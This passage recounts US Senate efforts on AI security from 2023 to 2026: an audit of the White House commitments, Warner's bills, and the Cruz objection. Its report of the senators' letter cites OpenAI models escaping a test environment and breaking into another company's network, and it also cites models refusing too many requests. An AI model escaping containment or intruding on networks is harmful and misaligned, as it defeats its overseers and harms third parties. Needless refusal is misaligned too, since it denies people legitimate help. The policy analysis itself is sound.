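Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all sixteen signers on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

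The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores for Warner's ten recipients are below, beside what each had signed and received.

| April 2023 recipient | Signed White House commitments | August 2023 letter | Score from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Extend commitments | 83% |
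| Anthropic | July 2023 | Extend commitments | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Extend commitments | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Extend commitments | 73% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Extend commitments | 67% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | Five questions | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Five questions | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | Five questions | 13% |
| Midjourney | No | Five questions | Not scored |
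| Percipient.ai | No | None | Not scored |

Model weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. It consisted of three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, including Meta, Apple, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each, and only Anthropic had publicly indicated that it had an insider risk programme. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. With eleven companies on zero and nobody above two points out of three, the average could not exceed 21%.)

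A company that scored zero here had published no evidence, but it may still have had protections. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most companies could say more without helping thieves, because each of the three points had been earned by at least one company. The item also fits some signers poorly. Scale AI mainly supplied data and testing, so it had fewer weights of its own to protect.

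High scores need the same caution. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so the 2023 breach could not count against OpenAI. They also could not tell whether a company changed its behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

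## How the inquiry fed into Senate legislation

Besides asking companies for promises, Warner could try to change the law through the Intelligence Authorization Act, which his committee drafts every year. The act authorises and directs the work of US intelligence agencies. The version the committee approved in June 2023 is the best-documented link between what AI companies told Warner and what he tried to put into law.

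### The 2023 authorisation bill

Warner described the connection between his inquiry and the bill in his letter to President Biden of 24 July 2023, which his office published in *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). One provision of the bill directed the president to establish a strategy for working with AI vendors, the businesses that use their products, and independent researchers. The strategy would cover both attacks on AI systems and attacks made with them.

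Warner wrote that conversations with leading vendors had "spurred" the provision. He said the vendors had confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity. His examples were suspected break-ins to their own networks, foreign attempts to write or improve malware with their tools, and foreign attempts to generate content that would mislead or intimidate voters.

Warner named three federal bodies that AI companies could already contact: CISA, the FBI and the Foreign Malign Influence Center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A company that caught foreign hackers using its chatbot could reasonably have called any of them, and the lack of a single point of contact may have been part of the problem. Warner himself complained that these bodies were not yet dealing with the full range of AI companies and researchers.

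Warner credited conversations with vendors, not written replies to his April letters. He did not name the vendors or say when they had spoken, so some may not have been among the ten companies he wrote to. Written replies could still have played a part, since they were due on 26 May and the committee acted in June. But Warner did not mention any, though he would have had good reason to cite a useful one.

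Warner's April questions had not covered reporting to the government either. A company could have raised the problem in writing only under question 16, his open request for advice.

The committee unanimously approved the bill containing the provision, but the bill was still pending when Warner wrote to Biden. He urged the president to pursue the outline of the strategy in the meantime.

### The Secure AI Act of 2024

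On 1 May 2024 Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who co-chaired the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus with him, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill had four main provisions, according to Warner's office in *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024).

The bill would have required NIST to update its National Vulnerability Database to cover flaws in AI systems, and CISA to update the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program or create a new process for those flaws. The program, which CISA sponsors, gives each publicly known software flaw a number, and NIST then adds the numbered flaws to its database.

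AI flaws can be hard to fit into such catalogues. A typical entry describes a bug in particular versions of a program, which the maker can fix with a patch. No patch removes prompt injection, so it is unclear what an entry for it would describe or when anyone could mark it as fixed.

NIST's workload was also an obstacle. The agency had warned earlier in 2024 that it would fall behind in processing ordinary bugs, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, and the bill would have given the same staff more to do. A spokesperson for Warner said the senator supported full funding for NIST. IBM endorsed the bill but urged Congress to pay for the work.

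The other three provisions would have:

- set up a public database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses, that organisations reported voluntarily
- brought government, companies and others together to develop good practice on supply-chain risks in training and maintaining models
- established an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to study attacks on AI systems, publish guidance, and give companies and academics a test-bed for research.

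None of this would have forced an AI company to report an incident or let anyone test its models.

Congress enacted at least part of the proposal for the security centre. The centre's legal basis is section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, according to the text of Warner's next bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The 2026 bill would amend section 6504 to add a research test-bed for companies and independent experts, so the enacted version apparently left out the test-bed proposed in 2024. Warner also proposed the catalogue updates, the incident database and the supply-chain work again in 2026, which suggests that Congress had not enacted them.

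### The Secure AI Development Act of July 2026

By 2026 Republicans controlled the Senate, and Warner was vice chair of the Intelligence Committee. On 21 July he announced a package of AI bills, most of them on subjects other than security, such as data centres' energy and water use, AI-generated sexual images, and worker retraining. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), published by his office, shows that the Secure AI Development Act was the bill closest to his 2023 letters.

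In a speech the same day, released by his office as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), Warner said Congress had been wrong to stand aside while social media spread. He argued that frontier models, the most advanced AI models, needed more security before release than "an ordinary software update".

Axios's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that the bill would require government testing of these models. The text is weaker than that suggests because the models would not have to pass any test. At least 21 days before release, a company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to its model, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then share security guidance based on its tests, but the company would not have to follow it. Operators of critical infrastructure could also use the test-bed to see how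 a new model might affect their systems.

A company that failed to give access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. Before acting, the attorney general would have to allow the company seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. The largest AI companies could easily afford the minimum fine, which is $36.5 million for a full year, but the bill sets no maximum.

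The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Unlike most of the July 2023 White House commitments, the bill could therefore cover a new model that was less powerful than existing ones but good at a dangerous task.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop the tests for deciding which abilities count as dangerous. Its members would come from several agencies and from outside government, including some experts who work for AI companies. Companies would also have to register their frontier models with NIST before release, although they could contest whether they needed to.

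The board would also develop ways to measure insider risk and recommend how much money and other resources companies should devote to safety and security research. Warner asked about neither in his April 2023 letters, so this part of the bill matches his later account of them more closely than it matches their text.

#### Incidents and software flaws

Warner modelled the bill's incident reporting on aviation. He said flying had become so safe partly because companies are encouraged to report problems and learn from them before they cause disasters. Under the bill, companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could report confirmed or suspected AI incidents to NIST, which would run a public database. NIST would remove the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named, and the reports themselves would be exempt from public records requests.

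This confidentiality might persuade more companies to report incidents, but it would also limit what customers could learn about a particular company. Some important incidents might also fall outside the scheme, because the bill defines a security incident mainly by the risk that someone could extract information through an AI system's operation or manipulate the system. The 2023 theft from OpenAI's employee forum, for example, might not count even if the company had chosen to report it.

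The bill again covers the flaw catalogues from 2024 and also addresses a newer concern, the number of flaws that AI systems are finding in ordinary software. NIST would have to plan how its database could handle them and help organisations decide which to fix first. Federal agencies would also review the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it secret for its own use. They would report on whether the process could handle flaws in AI systems without sending vendors too many notices.

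#### Foreign theft and sabotage

The NSA would run a pilot programme for at least three years to share threat intelligence with AI companies that supply the federal government. It would cover foreign break-ins, sabotage, and attempts to copy a model's abilities without permission. The pilot would mainly send government warnings to companies, whereas the vendors had complained in 2023 about getting reports to the government.

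CISA would lead the work on supply-chain practices. This part of the bill is broader than the April letters because, in addition to data, it covers software libraries and the computers companies use to train and run their models.

The bill, S. 5061, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* from the bill tracker PolicySoup. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chairs the committee.

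### The August 2026 letter to the administration

Warner kept sending letters after he became vice chair. On 4 August 2026, he and four other Democratic senators wrote to six senior Trump administration officials about Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The senators asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days, as Warner's office reported in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

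The senators were worried about how the government made decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. The government had cited a security concern but did not disclose it at the time. The senators wrote that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's restrictions.

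They wanted the government to have a role. They also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. But they complained that companies could not predict what the government would object to and did not know how to challenge its decisions. They asked which standards and legal powers officials were using, who made the decisions, and how a company could appeal.

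In one of the nine questions, the senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's own tests. This resembles question 3 from April 2023, which was about third-party testing.

The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They cited a company that OpenAI's models had broken into, which used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. That example is stronger evidence about how developers train models to refuse than about the Commerce Department, although the senators suggested that government pressure could make developers overcautious. They concluded that a reliable review process would need a law.

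### The September 2026 bill and the Cruz objection

On 24 September, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner told reporters he would seek unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

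The new bill was stricter than the one from July. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, more than twice the notice in the July bill. Warner had left incident reporting voluntary in July, but the new bill would require developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

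Warner made his request on the Senate floor on 29 September. He called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said that every senator he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to act. Schatz asked whether companies preparing for enormous stock market launches would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. He later told Honolulu Civil Beat that AI agents were already escaping and causing harm, as Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.

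Cruz's objection was enough to block the bill. According to Roll Call, he said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

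His complaint about haste was fair. The bill was five days old and would have created a regulator, and unanimous consent would have passed it without a committee hearing. Cruz said he was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

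Cruz and Warner were closer on the Commerce Department than the objection might suggest. In August Warner had criticised the department for acting against Anthropic without clear standards and asked how companies could appeal. A bill with a stronger appeals process might answer some of Cruz's concern about the board's authority. The dispute over state laws looks harder to settle, because Cruz had for two years favoured federal rules that would override them.

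Other Republicans did not all share his position. In a newspaper article published that day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory national security testing before release. Tillis, Warner's partner on the 2024 bill, was more cautious and talked about industry proposing its own rules, possibly with some form of certification.

President Trump met AI executives at the White House on the same day. Together they signed a commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. They added that it might make sense to turn the commitment's steps into law "over time".

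On 1 October Warner said he would keep pressing for the bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

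### The April questions and the later bills

Warner's office did not mention the April 2023 letters when it announced the 2024 bill or the July 2026 bill. In the table below, a link counts as documented only if Warner publicly said that contact with companies had led to the provision. The other rows show subjects that appear in both the letters and the bills, which is weak evidence of influence because Warner also had years of briefings, news reports and other letters to draw on.

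| April 2023 question | Later provision | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 3: third-party testing | Access for the NSA 21 days before release (July 2026) or for a safety board 45 days before (September 2026) | Shared theme only |
| 4: secure and accurate data | Supply-chain practices (2024 and July 2026) | Shared theme only |
| 5: model documentation | Standard formats for model cards, which give a model's technical details (July 2026) | Shared theme only |
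| 6: prompt injection | AI flaws in federal catalogues (2024 and July 2026) | Shared theme only |
| 8: unauthorised access | Insider-risk measures and intelligence on foreign theft (July 2026) | Shared theme only |
| 11: past incidents | Voluntary incident reports (2024 and July 2026), then mandatory ones (September 2026) | Shared theme only |
| 16: advice for policymakers | Strategy for working with AI vendors on security (2023) | Documented for conversations with vendors; shared theme only for the letters |
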